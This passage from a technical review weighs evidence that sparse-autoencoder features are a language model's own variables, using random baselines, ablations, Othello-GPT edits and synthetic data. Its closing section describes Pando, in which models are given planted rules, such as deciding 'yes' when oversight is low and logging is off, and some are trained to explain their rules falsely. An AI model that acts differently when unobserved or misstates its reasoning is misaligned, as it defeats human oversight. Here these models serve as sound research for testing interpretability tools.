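An edit that did nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. At the two layers other than layer 12, the full SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so the baselines came close mainly because hardly anything worked. Layer 12 is more informative, and there the two fully frozen baselines did clearly worse than the full SAE.

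Even so, the results weaken the usual argument from benchmark scores. The frozen decoder's directions were random, yet it scored 0.69 on probing and kept about 87% of the full SAE's advantage over guessing, assuming guessing gives 0.5. Someone who saw only the 0.69 might easily have taken it as evidence that the SAE had found the model's concepts.

### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

A partly random SAE can still learn a great deal. With a frozen decoder, the encoder has 73,728 × 2,304, or about 170 million, weights to train. A probe reads only the encoder's output, so a frozen decoder restricts it very little. The fairest baseline for a probe is the frozen encoder, which kept about 62% of the full SAE's advantage over guessing:

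(0.638 − 0.5) / (0.721 − 0.5) ≈ 0.62

The same applies to a share-price regression, which uses the features' activations but not their decoder directions. The frozen-encoder result suggests that the number of features accounts for much of the probing score, since the best of 73,728 random detectors will often correlate with a concept. It also suggests that learning when features should be active adds to the score.

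The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name implies. A direction d of length one at the limit has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u can be any direction perpendicular to it. Suppose the model has a true feature direction that is also perpendicular to r, as is nearly the case for most random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Training can then set u equal to the true direction, which gives d a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.09.

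The researchers argue that the soft-frozen SAE can't align with arbitrary true features, because the chance that a given direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation rules out close alignment, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to be useful. In Chanin's tests, SAEs detected artificial features almost perfectly with average similarities as low as 0.56.

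Their own results show that small movements away from the random start make a large difference to explained variance and editing. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the largest possible share of u fell from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the SAE still explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. With the same kind of random directions fully frozen, it explained 43% and scored 0.56. The movements did not help probing, where the fully frozen decoder did slightly better.

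The researchers instead suspect from the small movements that ordinary SAEs also learn mostly by slightly adjusting random directions. After 5% of its training, one unrestricted SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved by then. If the directions stay near their starting points, the features of ordinary SAEs depend partly on the random seed. This would fit the finding that many features change from one run to the next, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

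Another possible defence is that SAE features are meaningful in groups rather than individually. The researchers tested this by giving the probe five features instead of one. The best baseline then scored 3% to 8% below the full SAE, depending on the layer and design. They also point out that people label and steer features individually, so SAEs would lose much of their purpose if their features were meaningful only in groups.

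All three baselines work on the activations of a trained model. A partly random SAE can produce a readable feature for future deadlines because that information is already accessible in the activations. The frozen baselines therefore cast doubt on whether the SAE found the right units, but not on whether the language model learned anything. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

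### Random directions in a study of medical records

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) used a similar baseline in *TRAIL-UKB*, a clinical study. They trained a small transformer on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained SAEs on its two layers. For comparison, they also described each activation using only the most active of a set of random directions, and using several other methods.

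They judged each method partly by how well it rebuilt the activations. They also searched for simple rules that predict when a feature is active, such as "the event is reflux and the patient has gastritis". The rule score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance.

| Description of the activations | Variance left unexplained | Median rule score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.002 | 0.699 |
| Another learned dictionary | 0.075 | 0.300 |
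| Random directions | 0.672 | 0.220 |
| Original numbers, with a threshold | 0.809 | 0.751 |

The SAE clearly beat the random directions on both measures. But random directions scored higher on some measures of how strongly a feature is associated with a clinical context, such as an age group or another disease. A strong clinical association is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something special. The original numbers did best on the rule score, so SAE features are not the only ones that are easy to describe.

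Many of the SAE features resembled the single-token features of random language models. Of 7,167 features, 2,037 followed a rule that only named particular diagnosis codes. A random network would probably have such features too, because each code is a token. Features whose rules involved a patient's other diagnoses made up 16% of the features in the earlier layer and 33% in the later one, which resembles the rise in entropy that Heap and colleagues saw in trained models. A random-weights comparison would be most informative for these features that depend on other diagnoses.

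Antal and colleagues looked for features that do more than repeat a diagnosis by comparing each feature's context with the context expected from its diagnoses. One feature was active almost entirely on reflux, but patients with gastritis or duodenitis accounted for 99.6% of its activity, compared with an expected 31.2%. The feature therefore distinguishes between patients who have reflux. This comparison uses the cohort's own statistics as the baseline and needs no second network.

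They also used their features to identify people with treatment-resistant depression, with an AUC of 0.643. The classifier was a logistic regression on the activations as the SAE rebuilt them. If q holds the regression's weights and W the feature directions, then apart from constants

q · (Wz) = (Wᵀq) · z

so the researchers could rewrite the score as a weighted sum of the feature activities z without changing it. As with a change of coordinates, any other set of features that rebuilds the activations equally well would give almost the same AUC, so the AUC can't show which features are the model's own.

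### Running the baselines on share prices and diagnoses

To apply a random-weights baseline to the share-price forecast, researchers would randomise Gemma's weights, train a new SAE on layer 20 of the random model, and repeat every later step, including the selection of economic features and the yearly regressions. Reusing the original SAE would be unfair, because that SAE learned to reconstruct quite different activations.

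If the random model's features produced a similar Sharpe ratio, the words of the alerts would be enough to explain the forecast. A much lower ratio would show that Gemma's training matters, but Gemma could have either learned about language and economics or memorised what happened to the shares. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing on alerts published after Gemma's training data ended.

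A frozen baseline would keep the trained Gemma and train new SAEs on the same data, with the same number of features, but with their encoders frozen at random initial values. If the new SAEs forecast returns as well as the original one, the original features would not be needed for the forecast, and its success would not support the economic names given to them.

One random run is not enough, especially when the forecast is only slightly better than guessing. If researchers make m random versions and b of them score at least as well as the real one, an estimate of how surprising the real score would be if it were just another random version is

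p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If all 19 random versions do worse than the real one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip, so 19 would need about 228 hours. Larger models would need more.

A random version of FlatASCEND could reveal leakage in the study of hospital deaths. An order for comfort care is a single event in the record, and a random network could easily have a feature for it. If random features also predicted death almost perfectly from whole stays, that result would not require training. The comparison would be more informative about FlatASCEND if it used only the first 48 hours and excluded comfort-care orders, because the model would then have to combine less obvious signs.

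For the Alzheimer's study, researchers would randomise Pleiades's weights and retrain the second network, which makes the diagnosis. Information about fragment length might well survive, since a longer fragment has more tokens. If the second network still detected Alzheimer's and relied on length, Goodfire could not credit the discovery to what Pleiades learned from 1.9 trillion tokens. The finding about fragment length would be unaffected.

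Wesp and colleagues ran a random-weights baseline for BiomedParse, and it did far worse than the trained model at recognising anatomy. A frozen SAE on the trained model would also test whether the particular features matter.

The two kinds of baseline are most informative together:

| Random-weights model | Frozen SAE on the trained model | What the results would support |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts as well as the original | Any result | The inputs and the network's architecture are enough to explain the prediction |
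| Predicts worse | Predicts as well as the original | The model's training matters, but the SAE's particular features do not |
| Predicts worse | Predicts worse | Both the model's training and the SAE's training matter |

Even the last result would leave open whether the model uses the features.

Méloux and colleagues suggest finer versions of the test, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a copy saved partway through training. If randomising one block removed the forecast, that would show which part of the network made the information available. Testing a series of saved copies would show when in training the information became available. If the forecast improved early, while the model was learning simple word associations, it would probably need little of what the model learned later.

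## Experiments that change the input or the model's activations

Random baselines can show that a prediction depends on what a model learned, but not that the model uses the feature the prediction is based on. Researchers have to intervene to test that. They can change the input to check whether a feature tracks what its name describes, or change the activations to check whether the model's output depends on the feature.

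### Encoded but not needed

Two studies from 2020, on networks much smaller than today's, showed that a model can contain information that does not help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. Other versions had only singular subjects or only singular objects. The researchers compared probes on networks trained on these versions with probes on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

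| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The table gives the results for one network design, and guessing would score 50%. Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on general text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%. That was still above chance, and it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

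In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it had nothing to do with the right answer. Probes still detected the letter with accuracy well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with smaller activations, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information survive.

These experiments show that the networks did not need the property. They don't show how changing the property inside the networks would affect their behavior, because testing that requires an intervention.

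### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, intervened on BERT. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, then deleting that information from its activations should make its predictions worse. The researchers trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting a direction w of length one from an activation h means computing

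h′ = h − (w · h) w

Afterwards w · h′ is zero for every input, so nothing can be read along that direction.

Any deletion might harm the model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
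|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused. Probes detected them far more accurately than chance, yet deleting them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the layer they edited. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion (p = 0.871), although six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

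The figures for grammatical relations are much less informative, because deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves little information of any kind. The researchers checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Word accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also deleted other useful information.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with methods that change the activations less. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. For detailed part-of-speech labels, it deletes 45 directions instead of several hundred.

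| Property | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, broad | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The numbers are word accuracies. In this repetition, the original method lowered accuracy less than random deletion did for two of the three properties, so it provided no evidence that BERT used those two. With mean projection, deleting the property lowered accuracy more than the random control every time, and restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to about 97%. LEACE, which provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property, led to the same conclusion. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but deleting them lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points, not 87.

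### A board game in which decodable information guides the output

Researchers have also found decodable information that a model does use. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares such as "C5", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. The researchers also trained a model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on those games was 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

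Probes with a hidden layer could read whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% at the model's best layer. The error rate was about 26% on a version of the model with random weights, so training had made the board decodable.

To test whether the model used the board, the researchers picked one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They did this at several layers in turn, then let the model predict the next move. If the model used the board, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board. For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that could never arise in legal play, where the model could not have learned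 the right moves by rote, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler description of the same board. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when they classified squares as "mine, yours or empty", but never got above 75% with "black, white or empty". A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is, so a linear probe can't convert one description into the other. Adding a probe's direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

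Both kinds of edit worked about equally well, so their success did not show which description matches the model's own variables. Other evidence favours "mine and yours". That description needs only linear probes, and some of the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the sequence) attend only to one player's moves.

Late in the game, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed its moves in those positions, so it appears to use both the shortcuts and the board.

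In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), seven language models trained on Othello learned similar board features, with accuracy of up to 99%. This makes it less likely that the decodable board was peculiar to one model. The evidence that a model uses the board to choose its moves still comes from the editing experiments.

Othello suits this kind of test unusually well because the rules of the game determine exactly what the model should output after an edit. Researchers have no such standard for what a language model should say about a share price after they change its monetary-policy feature.

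### Features named "reasoning"

Researchers looking for features involved in reasoning often choose those that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. These features predict a label, so the evidence for choosing them is the same kind as the evidence from a forecast. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the words that usually come with it. They tested the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

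The researchers first found the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, including those with only a small effect. Of the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main combinations, 614 (44%) showed a large effect and 364 (26%) a negligible one. They tried several ways of inserting the words and counted only the strongest effect, which made it easier for a feature to fail.

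They then used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the 364 remaining candidates. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini wrote texts without reasoning that might activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine. It also rewrote the reasoning passages to keep their meaning while avoiding the feature's usual triggers. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the best reasoning passage, and a rewritten passage counted if it activated the feature less than a twentieth as strongly. No candidate passed the test, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down".

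This standard is demanding because even a good feature might fail if a capable model gets many attempts to fool it. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, for example, was inactive on some Arabic prefixes. Testing a few such well-understood features the same way would show how much of the failure rate comes from the test. The result also concerns the features' names, not the model's use of them. A model could use a feature for "Let's break down" to decide that a step-by-step solution should follow.

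Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs might capture such phrases better than reasoning itself. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue phrase, which has size 1 along one direction. The rest of what makes the text reasoning also has a typical size of 1, but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty reduces each activity by λ/2 and sets any smaller activity to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. Most of the other activities become zero, and together they keep only about 1% of their squared size. The SAE therefore represents the cue much better than the rest of the reasoning, even though its feature directions are perfect.

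The researchers also steered three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest activity on reasoning text.

| Steering | Accuracy on AIME (competition maths) | Accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 raised | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 raised | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 raised | 26.7% | 33.3% |

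In its conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* states that changing the features had little effect on benchmarks. That is true of feature 578 but not of the other two. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed or merely reasoned badly should score about 25%. Two of the steered models scored 13.6% and 20.2%, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. If so, the experiment shows that steering disrupted the model, but it shows little about whether the features take part in reasoning.

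### Readable features and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, examined whether SAEs with more accurate feature descriptions are also better for steering, which means raising a feature to make the model produce what the description says. They scored 90 SAEs on three language models for both. For description accuracy, they measured how well an AI model could use the descriptions to predict when the features are active. For steering, an AI judge rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and stayed fluent.

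They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The correlation was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and was absent or slightly negative in those with several hundred features active at a time. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best-described features within one SAE are the best for steering.

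Steering was poor, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues raised these to between 0.29 and 0.40 by choosing the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. The correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement from this selection was −0.07 (tau). They report this as evidence that interpretability no longer mattered after selection, but the figure does not measure how interpretability relates to the final steering score. An SAE that steered well to begin with had less room to improve, so the result does not show that interpretable features are useless for steering.

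### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The model's weights offer another source of evidence. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature with the parts of the model that could read it, without running any text through the model. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final activation by an output vector uₜ for each token t. If a feature's direction is d, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, its direct push towards that token is

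sₜ = d · uₜ

A feature that most strongly promotes the words "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" has a coherent role in the model's output. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed tests for this kind of coherence. A similar calculation shows how a feature would affect the next layer's attention heads. This can reveal that the feature helps move information, even when it promotes no particular word.

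The researchers then removed up to 100 of these flagged features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and compared the effects with those of removing other features active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the flagged feature changed the score of its associated token more than removing the other feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Removing features flagged for their role in attention also changed attention much more than removing their matched controls.

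The main advantage of this evidence over a forecast is that it doesn't depend on patterns in a dataset. However, part of the result follows from arithmetic. In the last layers, subtracting a direction that points towards a token's output vector must lower that token's score, whether or not the direction is one of the model's own variables, so an artificial direction could pass the same test. The effects on attention have a similar limitation. The weights can show what would happen if the model produced a given direction, but not whether that direction is the right way to divide up what the model produces.

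### One feature with many effects

A feature can contribute to a model's computation without having a consistent effect on its output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish features tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. A feature that helps with copying should make "apple" more likely in one text and "car" more likely in another.

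Researchers looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B using four tasks, three of which used arbitrary or invented words. For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and removed them together. In one task, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing their matched controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, though in one case accuracy fell by only 4.3 points.

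Next, the researchers removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If v₁, …, vₙ are these changes, each scaled to length one, their consistency is the average similarity between pairs:

C = average of vᵢ · vⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output the same way. Only three of 239 pointer-like features, counted separately for each task and SAE, had one consistent direction. Most had no pattern that the method could classify. Features tied to facts about cities more often had a few typical effects, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction. The study covered one layer of one model, so the proportions may differ in other layers or models.

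This complicates the common test of raising a feature's activation and checking whether the output matches the feature's name. A pointer-like feature could fail that test everywhere and still be essential to the task. Hoang and colleagues found its importance by measuring task accuracy rather than looking for a fixed change in wording.

### How interventions mislead

Steering can produce the expected output for the wrong reason, because the model's later layers were trained only on activations that actually occur. If a feature ranges from 0 to 5 on ordinary text, setting it to 15 may cause a striking change that never happens in normal use. Unusual activations don't always invalidate a test, since Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves when its activations were edited to represent impossible boards. But researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading result by keeping features within their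 normal range, checking that the output stays fluent, and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

Removing a feature that the model uses can leave the output unchanged because other parts of the model compensate. Suppose a model stores the same bit in h₁ and h₂ and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output. Similarly, in one Othello-GPT example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board at a single layer, and the next layer flipped it back, apparently because the original board could still be recovered from earlier activations. The edit held only when they repeated it in later layers.

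Another risk arises when researchers copy part of an activation from one run to another. In subspace patching, they run the model on inputs A and B, and replace only the part of B's activation that lies along a chosen direction v:

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

B's output can then resemble A's even if the model doesn't store the relevant information along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, which also affects subspaces with more than one dimension.

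A patch can mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (c, d). The first is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though a later layer would add it to the output if it were anything else. The model therefore can't use either number to distinguish A from B. Replacing B's component along v = (0.71, 0.71) with A's changes B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the output. Patching c alone or d alone would not change the output. Patching along v does so only because it converts a difference that the model ignores into a signal on a pathway that is normally inactive.

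Interventions can also seem to confirm algorithms a model doesn't use if researchers can freely choose how an algorithm's variables correspond to the model's activations. Suppose a model reports whether a + b is even. It might check whether each number is even and compare the results, or it might add the numbers and check the sum. To test the first algorithm, a researcher edits the model's activations to represent a as odd. If a lookup table can define that edit, the researcher can always choose an activation that produces the answer expected under the first algorithm. The same method would also confirm the second. Sutter and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that very flexible mappings can fit almost any algorithm. Using a linear mapping, and testing it on new inputs and on a model with random weights, reduces this risk.

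Even a simple edit that works does not show that the SAE found the units the model uses, because an SAE whose directions stayed close to random values did as well at causal editing as a fully trained one.

### Testing a feature that predicts an outside fact

These results suggest a practical order of tests. Suppose a feature named "monetary policy" helps a regression to forecast share prices from news alerts.

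1. Confirm the forecast on new data, with controls for leakage, memorisation and random features. If it fails, there is nothing about the model to explain.
2. Change the alerts. Insert words such as "rates" into unrelated news, and rewrite news about central banks without its usual vocabulary. The feature should follow the meaning, not the words.
3. Ask the language model itself whether the price will rise, and record ℓ, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for "rise" and "fall". If its answers bear no relation to returns, the regression is doing the forecasting.
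4. Remove the feature and ask again. If its activity is z and its direction is d, the effect is ℓ(h) − ℓ(h − zd). Subtracting only zd leaves the rest of the activation intact, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.
5. Remove at least 20 other features, one at a time, with similar activity on the same alerts. The named feature should have a clearly larger effect than these, and its removal should leave answers to unrelated questions alone.
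6. If removal has no effect, remove related features together and repeat the edit in later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.
7. Raise the feature within its normal range on alerts where it is weak. The answer should move in the direction that the model's treatment of real policy news would suggest.
8. Repeat the tests on other kinds of news, and with SAEs trained from different seeds.

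The fourth test connects the forecast to the model most directly. Chen and colleagues showed by steering that a sentiment feature can change Gemma's answers about share prices, but removing a feature is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

These experiments should measure changes in the model's answers rather than in its accuracy. If removing the feature flips 100 answers out of 1,000, and 50 go from right to wrong while 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the model used the feature. Such cancellation is likely with share prices, because the model predicts them barely better than guessing. If the regression's forecast depends on the feature but the model's answers change no more than they do for the matched features, even after the sixth test, then the feature is decodable but there is no evidence that the model uses it for this question.

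Medical models need a different version of the fourth test. FlatASCEND generates a patient's future events, so researchers could check whether removing a feature changes its predicted probability of death. Pleiades itself doesn't output a diagnosis, so researchers would have to remove its fragment-length features and check whether its DNA predictions change to learn whether it uses fragment length for its own task.

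## Tests on systems whose true features are known

Unlike with large language models, researchers can check features against the right answer in systems they build themselves, such as artificial activations made from chosen directions or networks trained to follow a chosen rule. Othello-GPT was close to such a system.

Researchers can also use such systems to test the scores. Chanin built a "perfect" SAE from the true features of some artificial activations. On one of the two *SAEBench* measures that remove features from classifiers, this SAE did worse than 11 of 35 SAEs that learned their features from the data. Judging by that measure, a researcher who did not know the true features would have preferred those 11.

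### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Before testing frozen baselines on real activations, the researchers behind *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested ordinary SAEs on artificial ones. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum:

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is a true feature direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random positive strength. Features activated independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, both matching the true values.

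To measure recovery, the researchers compared each true direction with the closest direction dⱼ that the SAE had learned:

recovery of fᵢ = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The best of 3,200 random directions would typically reach about 0.35, so a value above 0.8 is very unlikely to be luck.

In one version of the data, every feature was active equally often. In the other, the rates ranged from about once in 300,000 activations to once in 16, which is closer to the uneven rates in real SAEs.

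| SAE design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK found several times as many true features as the others. Explained variance therefore did not show which SAE was best.

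A rough calculation shows how the wrong directions can rebuild an activation so well. If the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of 0.35 to the activation, subtracting its contribution removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. Later directions may remove less, but even if each of 20 directions removed only 6% of what was left, together they would account for 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, of the squared length.

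When the features were active at unequal rates, the SAEs found almost only the most frequent ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average loss, so an SAE can reach a low loss without learning it. If a language model had a variable for a rare event, such as a company defaulting on its debt, an SAE might well miss it.

TopK's success with equal rates shows that an SAE can find the true features. The researchers suggest that TopK did better than BatchTopK because it allows exactly 20 active features on every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. TopK did better even though this restriction fit the data slightly less well. The true number of active features varied from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK allows for such variation while TopK does not.

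TopK's advantage may not extend to real models. On Gemma-2-2B, partly random TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, and the researchers conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. But they base this on the same benchmarks that they argue can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. TopK could have found more of Gemma's features without scoring higher.

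The researchers also argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. Correlated features probably would, but the test may have been unusually hard because it had only five dimensions for each active feature. The researchers' main SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had about 14 (2,304 dimensions and 160 active features). Nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma, so it is unclear which ratio is more realistic.

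### Artificial features that depend on one another

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the data more like language. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, made some tend to occur together, and arranged many in hierarchies, as if "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" was. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 features, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it.

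They then used each SAE feature to detect the true feature it matched best. They scored the detections with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974.

SAE probes also lost to dense probes on real language models. Those losses are only weak evidence that the models lack sparse, linear features, because the SAEs also lost on the artificial data, which consisted entirely of such features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and say that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption that features are directions. But an experiment on artificial data can't show that this assumption is true of language models.

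Better reconstruction sometimes went with worse recovery of the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they had learned to exploit the accidental overlap between directions.

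### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A decomposition that reproduces a layer's output may still misrepresent how the layer computes it. Olah (2025) gives a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, using a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Researchers use transcoders as simplified replacements for layers when tracing a model's computation.

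Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, began with a layer that turns each input number into its absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now also learned a feature for this input, which added the following to the output:

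p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. When x = p, the product p·x is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p, which is correct. One active feature has replaced three, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. But the original layer processes each number separately and has no computation specific to p.

If the third input falls from 1 to 0.5, the original layer outputs (1, 1, 0.5, 0, …). If only the new feature is active, p·x is 2.5 and the transcoder instead outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …). Its first two outputs have fallen although their own inputs stayed the same. Someone who used the transcoder to explain the layer would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the third input.

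Such a feature could also predict an external outcome. If thousands of news alerts announce dividend cuts in the same words, a feature for that wording could predict the usual fall in the share price, even if the language model processes each part of the alert separately.

Olah found that these features formed when an input was repeated often and the pressure towards sparsity was strong. One remedy is to compare the two networks' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The extra training penalty is

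‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

At p, the layer's table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The table for the new feature has ones everywhere, so the penalty is 6, one for each false dependence. Adding the penalty removed the feature for p but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

The remedy has limits, because a transcoder can learn to adjust its Jacobian with features that barely affect the output, and in a real model with superposition, an exact Jacobian match may not be desirable. Olah calls the work very preliminary and has low confidence in its claims. The work shows that a replacement can be unfaithful, but not that this is common in language models.

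### Predicting the decisions of models with planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in a real language model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named pieces of information, called fields. Each copy followed its own randomly chosen decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. For example, a copy might output "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

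The researchers also trained some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and some to give only their decision. This matters because an interpretability tool may seem useful even when asking the model would have worked as well.

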